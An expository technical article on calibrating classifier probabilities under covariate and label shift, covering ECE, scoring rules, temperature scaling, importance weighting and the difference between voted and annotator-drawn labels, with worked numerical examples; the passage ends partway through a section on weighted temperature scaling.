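# Calibration under covariate shift and the assumption of one correct label

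## What calibration, covariate shift and voted labels are

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classes occur. For example, among inputs where the predicted class has a probability of 0.9, the prediction should be right about nine times in ten. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a classifier that makes many mistakes can still be calibrated if it gives its predictions correspondingly low probabilities.

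Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions and confirms that its probabilities are accurate for the hospital's own patients. A clinic in another city then adopts the classifier. The clinic's patients are older, its camera is different, and it sees images daily that were rare at the hospital. Its dermatologists also disagree about some images. For one mole, seven out of ten say benign and three say melanoma. A probability of 0.9 for "benign" can now mislead in two ways. The hospital checked the probabilities on a different mix of images, so they may not be accurate at the clinic. And for the disputed mole, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before anyone can measure how often the classifier is right.

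The case is constructed. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use skin lesions as a motivating example in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. But for ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 lesion images, they had to simulate nine dermatologists per image, with a mean agreement of 75%, because no study of individual readers is public for that collection.

### Three strengths of calibration

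Write $S = (S_1, \dots, S_K)$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to the $K$ classes, and $Y$ for the label. The predicted class $\hat{Y}$ is the one with the largest probability, and that largest probability, $\hat{S}$, is the classifier's confidence. The weakest of the usual definitions, top-label calibration, concerns the confidence alone:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{S} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

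*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a simple example of calibration, in which a classifier has confidence 0.7 on each of ten inputs and gets seven right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction at 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but neither error is very informative on its own.

Top-label calibration leaves the other classes free. Imagine that the skin classifier gives 100 images the same probabilities: 0.7 for a mole, 0.2 for a harmless keratosis and 0.1 for melanoma. If 70 are moles, 10 are keratoses and 20 are melanomas, the confidence of 0.7 is exactly right, and melanoma is twice as common as its probability implies. Class-wise calibration rules this out by making the same demand of each class separately:

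$$P(Y = k \mid S_k = p) = p \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } p.$$

Canonical calibration goes further and conditions on the whole list of probabilities at once:

$$P(Y = k \mid S = s) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every list } s.$$

The three definitions are equivalent when there are only two classes. With more classes, canonical calibration implies both of the others, but class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with 40 inputs and three classes. For each class, the predicted probabilities match how often the class occurs. But among the 20 inputs with confidence 0.4, the classifier gets only seven right, an accuracy of 0.35. This is possible because the class-wise definition groups together all inputs for which the classifier gives class 1 a probability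 of 0.4, including ten for which it gives another class a higher probability. Class 1 occurs more often than predicted among those ten, which offsets its occurring less often than predicted among the rest.

A user who acts on the less likely classes, as a doctor must when there is a small probability of melanoma, may want the canonical form. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes. Most work on covariate shift uses only the top-label form, as Dong, Jiang and Yang observe in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026). From here on, "calibration" without a qualifier means the top-label form.

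### Measuring the gap

Confidence is a continuous quantity, so hardly any two inputs share exactly the same value, and nobody can compute the conditional probability above from a finite sample. The standard way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

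where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of predictions in the bin that match their labels and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence there. Take 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, and 40 with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.65. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.$$

Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74. The gap is only 0.04 because the classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so the errors partly cancel. Measuring the gap in each bin separately prevents this, but errors within a bin can still cancel. The measured calibration error also depends somewhat on the number of bins.

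A low ECE is also compatible with a useless classifier. One that gave every image the overall class frequencies of the hospital would be perfectly calibrated and would distinguish nothing. For this reason people also report proper scoring rules, which are losses computed prediction by prediction. Two are in general use. For a prediction $s$ and a label $y$,

$$\text{log loss} = -\log s_y, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (s_k - y_k)^2,$$

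where $y_k$ is 1 for the class that the label names and 0 for the others. (Some writers halve the Brier score; this version runs from 0 to 2.) A rule is proper if, when labels come from a distribution $q$, no prediction has a lower expected loss than $q$ itself, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Both rules are strictly proper. Suppose that a label is "benign" with probability 0.7 and "melanoma" with probability 0.3. The expected losses, with natural logarithms, are then:

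| Probability given to "benign" | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The minimum is at 0.7 in both columns, and it is not zero. Silva Filho and colleagues use ten examples in which inputs with identical features sometimes have different labels. Their classifier's average Brier score is 0.71. Of this, 0.19 is calibration loss, which correcting the probabilities could remove, and the other 0.52 comes from giving the same probabilities to inputs of different classes. They also split the total another way, in which 0.45 is irreducible because even a classifier that gave the exact class probabilities for each input would have that score. The irreducible part is zero only if the input fully determines the label.

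### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for a miscalibrated classifier leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its outputs. A neural network first computes a score for each class, the logit $z_k$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ beforehand:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j / T}}.$$

With two classes and logits (2, 0), the first class gets probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.88$ at $T = 1$, which is the unadjusted output. At $T = 2$, dividing by $T$ turns the logits into (1, 0), and the probability falls to 0.73. Values of $T$ below 1 sharpen the probabilities. The order of the classes stays the same for every $T$, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

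$T$ is set to the value that gives the lowest average log loss on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held out from training. The loss is convex in $1/T$, so the minimum is easy to find. At the minimum, the average log loss on the actual labels equals the average log loss expected if the labels were drawn from the adjusted probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove this in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* and note an exception. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which can happen by luck when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 1.

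Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether probabilities for a yes-or-no event were calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it popular in machine learning. The paper found that the accurate networks of the time were markedly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised the original ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to fit, and the calibration set held only 5,000 images, which helps explain the increase. These networks are now nearly a decade old, but temperature scaling is still the most popular calibration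 method, according to Mattei and Loureiro, and the widely used scikit-learn library includes it.

In their 2017 experiments, Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test examples all come from the same distribution. This assumption fails for the lesion classifier at its new clinic.

### Kinds of shift

The source is the setting that supplied the labelled data, and the target is the setting in which people use the classifier. We write $p$ for probabilities in the source and $q$ for probabilities in the target. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes from source to target.

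Under covariate shift (statisticians call an input a covariate) the inputs change and the labels given the inputs do not:

$$p(x) \neq q(x), \qquad p(y|x) = q(y|x).$$

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits the formulation of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. For example, a phone app that names fruit might be trained on photographs taken in bright shops and then used in dim kitchens. Dark pictures become more common, but any given dark picture is as likely to show a pear as before.

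Label shift reverses the roles. The class frequencies change, while the inputs within each class look the same as before:

$$p(y) \neq q(y), \qquad p(x|y) = q(x|y).$$

Kimura and Hino call this "target shift", where "target" means the label, not the new setting. For example, fewer people with a cough have influenza in summer, but those who have it cough in the same way. The probability of the label given the input therefore changes as well. If a set of symptoms is four times as likely with influenza as without it, a patient with those symptoms has a 0.50 probability of influenza when one patient in five has it, but only 0.17 when one in twenty does.

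The third possibility is that the distribution of the label given the input changes, $p(y|x) \neq q(y|x)$, for a reason other than a change in class frequencies. The same text message about a missed parcel may be genuine nine times in ten one year and, once fraudsters copy the wording, five times in ten the next.

Unlabelled inputs from the target can show that $q(x)$ differs from $p(x)$, but not that $p(y|x)$ is unchanged, which covariate shift also requires. In the clinic, a new camera is plausibly a covariate shift. But if the labels come from biopsies, and moles that look alike are more often malignant at seventy than at thirty, then the shift to older patients also changes $p(y|x)$ for a classifier that receives only the photograph. Whether $p(y|x)$ changes therefore depends on what the input includes and where the labels come from.

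Covariate shift is appealing because it leaves the source labels usable. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) were early to pose the problem of calibrating a classifier's probabilities for the target, given labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. Their solution, and the most common one since, counts each source example in proportion to its importance weight, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$.

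### What a label records

All the formulas so far contain a label $y$, but none of them defines how it is obtained. For the mole that seven dermatologists called benign and three called melanoma, $y$ could be any of three things.

The annotator distribution, $\pi(y|x)$, is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives input $x$ the label $y$. The ten answers give a rough estimate of 0.7 for benign and 0.3 for melanoma. With ten readers, the standard error is about 0.14, so a second panel could easily split six to four or eight to two.

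The voted label is the label that most annotators chose, here "benign". A unanimous vote would give the same label. Most datasets keep only this label, and so do the calibration sets drawn from them.

The drawn label is the answer of one annotator picked at random. For this mole it is "benign" with probability 0.7 and "melanoma" with probability 0.3. Tao and colleagues call it the "true label", which is confusing because it can change from draw to draw.

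The choice between drawn and voted labels determines which confidences count as calibrated. Suppose that for each of many moles, seven in ten dermatologists say "benign", and a classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.7 every time. It is calibrated against drawn labels, because about 70% of them are "benign". The voted labels are all "benign", so against those it is underconfident by 0.3, and a temperature fitted to these moles alone would push its confidence towards 1. A classifier that gives "benign" 0.99 for these moles is almost calibrated against the voted labels but overconfident by 0.29 against the drawn ones.

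Losing the three dissenting votes would matter little if they were mistakes, since voting is a good way to remove mistakes. But competent annotators can also disagree because the photograph does not determine the label or because the task leaves room for judgement. This is called label ambiguity, and a vote removes the resulting disagreement just as thoroughly. In practice the two causes mix, and a tally of seven to three does not show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

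The condition that defines covariate shift, $p(y|x) = q(y|x)$, can hold when an input's label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 as well as when they are 1 and 0. Tao and colleagues nevertheless write that calibration under covariate shift "assumes a unique ground truth throughout". Does correcting a classifier for changed inputs require each input to have one correct label?

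## When a change of inputs breaks calibration

A change of inputs does not always damage calibration, so the first step is to check whether it has. Suppose the skin classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.8 for two kinds of photograph. The lesion is benign in 90% of the sharp photographs and 60% of the blurred ones. At the hospital, two thirds of the photographs with this probability are sharp, so the share of benign lesions among them is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, and the classifier is calibrated. At the clinic, two thirds are blurred, so the share is (0.9 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.7. The share is lower only because the clinic has a different mix of sharp and blurred photographs, since any given photograph is as likely to show a benign lesion at the clinic as at the hospital.

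### The labels behind a score

Call the probability that a classifier gives to a class its score for that class. The law of total probability splits the frequency of class $k$ at score $s$ according to the input:

$$P(Y = k \mid S = s) = \int P(Y = k \mid x, s)\, p(x \mid s)\, dx,$$

where $p(x|s)$ is the distribution of inputs among those that receive score $s$. The classifier computes the score from $x$ alone, so once $x$ is known, the score adds no information about the label, and $P(Y = k|x, s)$ is just $P(Y = k|x)$. Hence

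$$P(Y = k \mid S = s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x|s)}\bigl[P(Y = k \mid x)\bigr].$$

The frequency of label $k$ among inputs with a given score is the average of $P(Y = k|x)$ over those inputs. Under covariate shift, $P(Y = k|x)$ is the same in the source and the target, so the frequency can change only if the mix of inputs with that score changes.

Dong and colleagues state this as a necessary and sufficient condition, which they call the expectation consistency condition. The label frequencies at every score are the same in source and target if and only if, for every class $k$ and score $s$,

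$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x|s)}\bigl[P(Y = k \mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x|s)}\bigl[P(Y = k \mid x)\bigr].$$

The proof applies the derivation above once to each setting. The condition is much weaker than $p(x) = q(x)$, since the mix of inputs at each score can differ between the two settings as long as both mixes have the same average. Dong and colleagues build a training loss from this condition.

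The same argument works for the whole list of probabilities or for confidence alone. For confidence, we average the probability that the predicted class is the label. This version requires the same classifier in both settings, because a retrained one could predict a different class for the same input.

The derivation does not require $P(Y = k|x)$ to be 0 or 1, so it holds for drawn labels as well as voted ones.

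### A shift that does no harm

Dong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a single number $x$ as the input. Source inputs follow a normal distribution centred at −0.5 and target inputs one centred at +0.5, both with variance 1. The score for class 1 is $1 - 0.25x^2$, and the true probability of class 1 is $1 - 0.5|x|$. (Both formulas turn negative outside the range from −2 to 2, so the example works only if both distributions stop there.)

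The two inputs with a score of 0.75 are $x = -1$ and $x = +1$, and the true probability at each is 0.5. In the source, 73% of the inputs with this score are at −1 and 27% are at +1. In the target, these percentages are reversed. The average true probability is 0.5 in both, so the score is too high by 0.25 in both. Each of the other scores also has the same error in the source and the target, because both curves are symmetric about zero.

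Without the symmetry, the same shift does damage. Keep the inputs and the scores, but let the true probability be 0.9 at −1 and 0.34 at +1. The frequency of class 1 at score 0.75 is then

$$0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.34 = 0.75 \ \text{(source)}, \qquad 0.27 \times 0.9 + 0.73 \times 0.34 = 0.49 \ \text{(target)}.$$

The score is right in the source and too high by 0.26 in the target.

The condition concerns the gap at each score, but ECE also depends on how often each score occurs. In the earlier example with an ECE of 0.08, the gap was 0.10 at confidence 0.90 and 0.05 at confidence 0.60. If the gaps stay the same in the target but the share of predictions at confidence 0.90 rises from 60% to 90%, the ECE rises to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095, even though the condition holds. If a classifier has no gap at any score in the source, the condition guarantees that it has none in the target,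 so its ECE stays at zero.

A classifier whose score equals $P(Y = k|x)$ for every input stays calibrated under any covariate shift. All inputs with score 0.7 have a true probability of 0.7, so their average is 0.7 however the shift reweights them. Pampari and Ermon make the same observation about a classifier that has learned the true relationship. But source labels carry no information about inputs that never occur in the source, so a classifier trained on those labels can be expected to match $P(Y = k|x)$ only within the source's range of inputs.

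A classifier can be well calibrated on the source data without giving each input its true probability. The skin classifier was perfectly calibrated at 0.8, although the photographs it scored 0.8 had true probabilities of 0.9 or 0.6. An extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the hospital's overall class frequencies. It is calibrated at that hospital, but any shift that makes benign lesions more or less common breaks its calibration.

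### A shift that does harm

Pampari and Ermon construct a case in which calibration fails. Their inputs are points on a plane, with source and target points following normal distributions that have different covariance matrices. The probability of a positive label depends on the horizontal coordinate in the same way for both. They train a small neural network on a limited number of source points, so that its outputs differ from the true probabilities. They then calibrate it on held-out source data with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from scores to label frequencies.

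Calibration is good in the source, where between 70% and 80% of the points with a calibrated probability between 0.7 and 0.8 are positive. In the target, nearly all the points in that band are positive. By the averaging formula, the band must contain points with quite different true probabilities, and those from the target must mostly be almost certain to be positive. The network is therefore underconfident in this band by 0.2 to 0.3. Overconfidence is the more familiar fault in neural networks, but a shift can cause either error.

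Calibrating on source data can make a network's calibration on the target worse, as it did in Pampari and Ermon's example with isotonic regression. The problem came from using source points as the calibration set rather than from isotonic regression itself, which gave clearly different probabilities when they fitted it to labelled target points.

### Measurements on real data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is the usual reference for the effect in practice. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026), the 2019 paper showed that temperature scaling and other standard fixes for calibration work less well on image classifiers under shift, but did not explain why.

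Later measurements show how much calibration can worsen. Dong and colleagues calibrated a network on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Its ECE was 3.84% on those kinds of images and 22.3% on photographs of the same classes of object. For a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ECE rose from 1.47% on photographs to 55.8% on sketches.

They also trained three networks on two collections of handwritten digits and tested them on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs. The uncorrected ECEs were 61.9%, 68.2% and 80.8%, and temperature scaling only reduced them to 61.3%, 68.1% and 77.2%. If the third network was overconfident throughout, its uncorrected ECE implies that it was right less than 20% of the time, while guessing among ten digits would give 10%. The photographs are probably so unlike the handwritten digits that nothing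 in the training data keeps the scores near the true probabilities. Calibration with labels from SVHN itself did correct the error, bringing the ECEs of all three networks to about 1% or below.

A high ECE on new inputs is not always the fault of the shift, though. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school examinations. They then tested it on three other collections. They also fine-tuned separate copies on two of those collections, which makes it possible to compare the ECE with and without a shift:

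| Test questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy | ECE after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy | ECE after fine-tuning on the test collection's own training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.81% | 6.54% | 6.54% |
| SciQ (science) | 92.43% | 6.72% | 6.42% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.81% | 18.25% | 17.24% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.07% | 25.42% | – |

The shift to ARC-Challenge accounts for about one percentage point of the increase in the middle columns, where the ECE nearly tripled, because the copy fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge did almost as badly. The rest of the increase is associated with questions that are harder for the model whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. The comparison is imperfect, because ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions, half as many as ARC-Easy, and a small training set may raise the ECE. There is no such comparison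 for CommonsenseQA, and its questions have five possible answers instead of four, so more than the inputs changed.

Xie and colleagues found that ECE is lowest early in training and then rises while accuracy barely improves, so they penalise a model for moving away from the predictions of an early version of itself. The method uses no target data, yet it cut the ECE from 18.25% to 9.25% on ARC-Challenge and from 25.42% to 12.48% on CommonsenseQA, which also suggests that much of the error was ordinary overconfidence from fine-tuning.

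They also tested image classifiers on copies of CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10 altered by noise, blur, compression artefacts and changes in brightness. Their method had a lower ECE than most of its rivals at every severity of corruption. These corruptions are close to a pure change of inputs as long as the object stays recognisable. Heavy blur may also make people disagree about what the object is, but the benchmark keeps the original label.

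### Looking for a shift without labels

Anyone with unlabelled inputs from both settings can test whether the input distribution has changed. They can pool equal numbers of inputs from the source and the target, train a classifier to predict each input's origin, and measure its accuracy on held-out inputs. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat 50% except by luck. With 1,000 held-out inputs the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is good evidence of a change. An accuracy of 51% is ambiguous, because the distributions may be the same or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. Pampari and Ermon train this kind of classifier to estimate importance weights.

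Inputs can change without a loss of calibration. In Dong and colleagues' symmetric example, the best possible rule for telling source inputs from target inputs guesses "source" for negative $x$ and "target" for positive $x$, and is right about 67% of the time. Yet the calibration gap at every score is the same in both settings. A histogram of the scores would not reveal the change in inputs either, since each score is equally common in both settings.

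Comparing source and target inputs that have the same score is more useful. If no classifier could tell them apart at any score, the inputs with each score would have the same distribution in the source and target, and under covariate shift the expectation consistency condition would hold. The condition can also hold when a classifier can tell them apart. In the symmetric example, the sign of $x$ correctly identifies whether an input with score 0.75 came from the source or the target 73% of the time, but this difference doesn't break calibration.

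All of this assumes that $P(Y|x)$ is unchanged, which no one can check from unlabelled inputs alone. Suppose two clinics produce identical collections of photographs. At one, each photograph has the same label probabilities as at the hospital, but at the other, the probabilities of "benign" and "melanoma" are swapped. Any calculation that uses only the photographs must give the same answer for both clinics, so it is wrong for at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, call it "hopeless" to reason about uncertainty in the target without information about the type of shift.

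Even a few target labels help. With 100 labelled inputs at a score of 0.75, the standard error of the label frequency is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 0.49 but not to 0.72.

Bahi's work on graph neural networks shows how much can depend on missing labels. These networks classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, using the features of each item and its neighbours. In a simplified, exactly solvable two-class model, a network calibrated in the source has confidence $\sigma(t)$ in the target but accuracy $\sigma(\kappa t)$. Here $t$ is the size of the logit, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, and $\kappa$ is a single number that depends on the shift. If $\kappa = 0.5$ and $t = 2$, the confidence is 0.88 and the accuracy is 0.73. A temperature of $1/\kappa = 2$ removes the error.

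On five real graphs, one temperature chosen using the target labels restored calibration every time. Without labels, the method has to estimate the target accuracy to find $\kappa$, and those estimates were unreliable on the same graphs. Bahi's shifts alter the links between items and the noise in their features, which can change the label probabilities given the features, so they are broader than covariate shift. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that label-free estimates can be unreliable than as a measurement of what covariate shift does.

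### Why label shift is different

Under label shift, even a classifier that gives the exact source probability for every input loses its calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this with two classes of points on a plane, each with its own normal distribution. In the source, each class makes up half of the points. In the target, class 0 makes up 20% and class 1 makes up 80%, while the points within each class are distributed as before. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

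$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\, p(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w(k)\, p(k \mid x)}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The class weights are $w(0) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and $w(1) = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. For a point on the boundary, where both classes had a probability of 0.5, the probability of class 1 becomes

$$\frac{1.6 \times 0.5}{1.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

A source probability of 0.4 becomes 0.73 on the target, and 0.6 becomes 0.86. Podkopaev and Ramdas plot the target points with source probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. If the classifier were still calibrated, about half of these points would belong to class 1, but far more than half do.

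The effect also appears in trained networks. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the rarest class had a tenth of its original images. When they tested the classifiers on data with equal class sizes, accuracy fell and calibration error rose. Their method estimates the new calibration error from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. This is possible because assuming label shift restricts the target inputs to a mixture of the source classes in new proportions, which can be worked out from the inputs.

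A classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift, because a change in class frequencies also changes the distribution of inputs. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example, label shift puts more target points on the class 1 side of the boundary, but covariate shift could equally produce the same unlabelled points. A point on the boundary would still have a 0.5 probability of belonging to class 1 under covariate shift, but a 0.8 probability under label shift.

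Choosing between label shift and covariate shift requires knowing how the labels arise. Podkopaev and Ramdas associate label shift with cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with cases where the input causes the label. If the labels come from biopsies, a rise in melanoma suggests label shift, because the disease causes both the label and the lesion's appearance. If they come from dermatologists who see only the photograph, covariate shift is the more natural assumption, as long as dermatologists at the clinic and the hospital read photographs the same way.

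## Reweighting labelled source data

Under covariate shift, the hospital's labelled images are still usable at the clinic, but they are in the wrong proportions. The importance weight, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, corrects this. If images of some kind are three times as common at the clinic, each one in the hospital's calibration set counts three times.

### From the target loss to the source loss

Let $\ell(x, y)$ be a loss that depends on one input and its label, such as the log loss or the Brier score of the classifier's output for $x$. Its average over the target equals a weighted average over the source:

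$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x,y)] &= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\, q(x)\, q(y|x)\, dx && \text{(definition)} \\
&= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\, q(x)\, p(y|x)\, dx && \text{(covariate shift)} \\
&= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, p(x)\, p(y|x)\, dx && \text{(needs } p(x) > 0 \text{ wherever } q(x) > 0\text{)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)] && \text{(definition of } w\text{)}
\end{aligned}
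$$

The derivation uses the covariate shift assumption once, to replace $q(y|x)$ with $p(y|x)$. This step holds for any kind of label in the calibration set. According to Kimura and Hino, Shimodaira used the weighted loss in 2000 to train models under covariate shift. Pampari and Ermon apply the same identity to the loss used to fit a calibration method.

The next step divides by $p(x)$, so every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's images come from a type of camera that the hospital has never used, and the camera leaves a visible mark on every image. No weighting of the hospital's images can represent these. The weighted average then covers only the other nine tenths of the target, and the weights average 0.9 over the source instead of 1.

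### Two groups of inputs

Take a classifier with two classes that gives every input the same confidence, 0.92. Some inputs are easy and some are hard, and hard ones are more common in the target:

| Inputs | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Accuracy against voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 3 | 0.80 |

The accuracy in the source is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92, so the classifier is calibrated there. Weighting the source examples gives

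$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.80 = 0.86,$$

which is the accuracy in the target. The confidence is therefore too high by 0.06 in the target, and finding this out takes no target labels. Lowering the confidence to 0.86 restores calibration. The new value is still too low for the easy inputs and too high for the hard ones, but a calibration method that sees only the score cannot separate them.

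The price is precision. In a calibration set of 1,000 source examples, the 200 hard ones carry 60% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on a fifth of the data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.5^2 + 200 \times 3^2} = 500.$$

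This is a rule of thumb, because the formula depends only on the weights and not on how much the losses vary. It is close here, since dividing the weighted number of correct predictions by the total weight gives an estimated accuracy with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and with 500 labelled target examples the standard error would be 1.6.

### When the weights become large

For a large calibration set, the effective sample size is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, which is 2 in the example. The same quantity appears in the variance bound that Pampari and Ermon use. They take it from earlier work on importance weighting and state it in terms of the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. In the simplest case, for a loss between 0 and 1,

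$$\text{Var}_p[w\,\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_p[w^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\right)^2.$$

For the accuracy in the two-group example, the bound on the variance is 2 − 0.86² = 1.26, and the actual variance is 0.89. Log loss has no upper limit, so this form of the bound does not apply to it directly.

The mean squared weight can grow very fast as the source and target distributions move apart. Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 in both settings, and the two means differ by $\Delta$. Then $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = e^{\Delta^2}$. For 1,000 source examples, the effective sample size is about 370 when $\Delta = 1$, 18 when $\Delta = 2$, and less than one when $\Delta = 3$. Small shifts in many features can have the same effect. With ten independent features, each shifted by 1, the mean squared weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

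The variance of the weights can even be infinite. If both distributions have the same centre but the target has at least twice the variance of the source, inputs far from the centre are so much more common in the target that $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ is infinite. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that the weights have a finite range when the inputs are discrete, but that for continuous inputs the range is probably unbounded and the variance possibly infinite. A calibration set of ordinary size will probably contain none of the rare inputs with enormous weights, so its effective sample size may not reveal the problem.

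### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for photographs, but the weight depends only on their ratio. The classifier that detects a change of inputs, by telling source inputs from target inputs, also supplies this ratio. Train it on equal numbers of both and let $g(x)$ be the probability that it should give to "source". By Bayes' rule,

$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{g(x)}.$$

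For an easy input in the example, $g = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3$ and the weight is 0.5. For a hard one, $g = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4$ and the weight is 3. If the numbers of source and target inputs differ, the ratio must be multiplied by $n_s/n_t$, the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

This classifier, usually called a discriminator, must itself give accurate probabilities. An input with $g = 0.02$ has a weight of 49, and one with $g = 0.01$ has a weight of 99, so an error of one percentage point can double the weight. A discriminator can be highly accurate at telling the two settings apart and still make such errors. Pampari and Ermon warn that a discriminator trained on few examples can overfit and become too confident that source inputs come from the source, which makes the weights of those inputs too small.

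Kimura and Hino describe other ways to estimate the ratio. Some methods choose the weights so that the reweighted source has the same average features as the target, and others minimise a squared error or a divergence between the two. All of them are much less accurate when the distributions are far apart. One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets that lead gradually from source to target, estimate the ratio for each step, and multiply the results.

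Most work on calibration instead changes the discriminator's input. Given raw pixels, a discriminator may separate photographs from sketches almost perfectly, which leaves nearly every source image with a weight close to zero. Pampari and Ermon therefore run the discriminator on features from a late layer of a neural network. Some of their networks come from domain adaptation, which trains a classifier on labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. A common form trains the features so that a discriminator cannot easily distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The two feature distributions then overlap more than the image distributions do, and the weights vary less.

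With this change, the identity applies to features, so the derivation requires $p(y|f) = q(y|f)$, where $f$ stands for the features of an input. Covariate shift on the inputs does not guarantee this. For example, if a network's features do not record whether a photograph is sharp or blurred, $p(y|f)$ can change because the clinic has more blurred photographs. In the two-group example, features that did not separate easy inputs from hard ones would give every input a weight of 1, and the estimated accuracy would stay at 0.92. Features that are distributed similarly in both settings give steady weights, but they can leave out the differences that the weights should correct.

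### Weighted temperature scaling

Pampari and Ermon's method is ordinary temperature scaling with weights in the loss. They hold out 30% of the source data as a calibration set, train a small neural network as the discriminator, and compute a weight $\hat{w}_i$ for each calibration example. The temperature is then

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_i \hat{w}_i \,\bigl[-\log s_{y_i}(x_i; T)\bigr],$$

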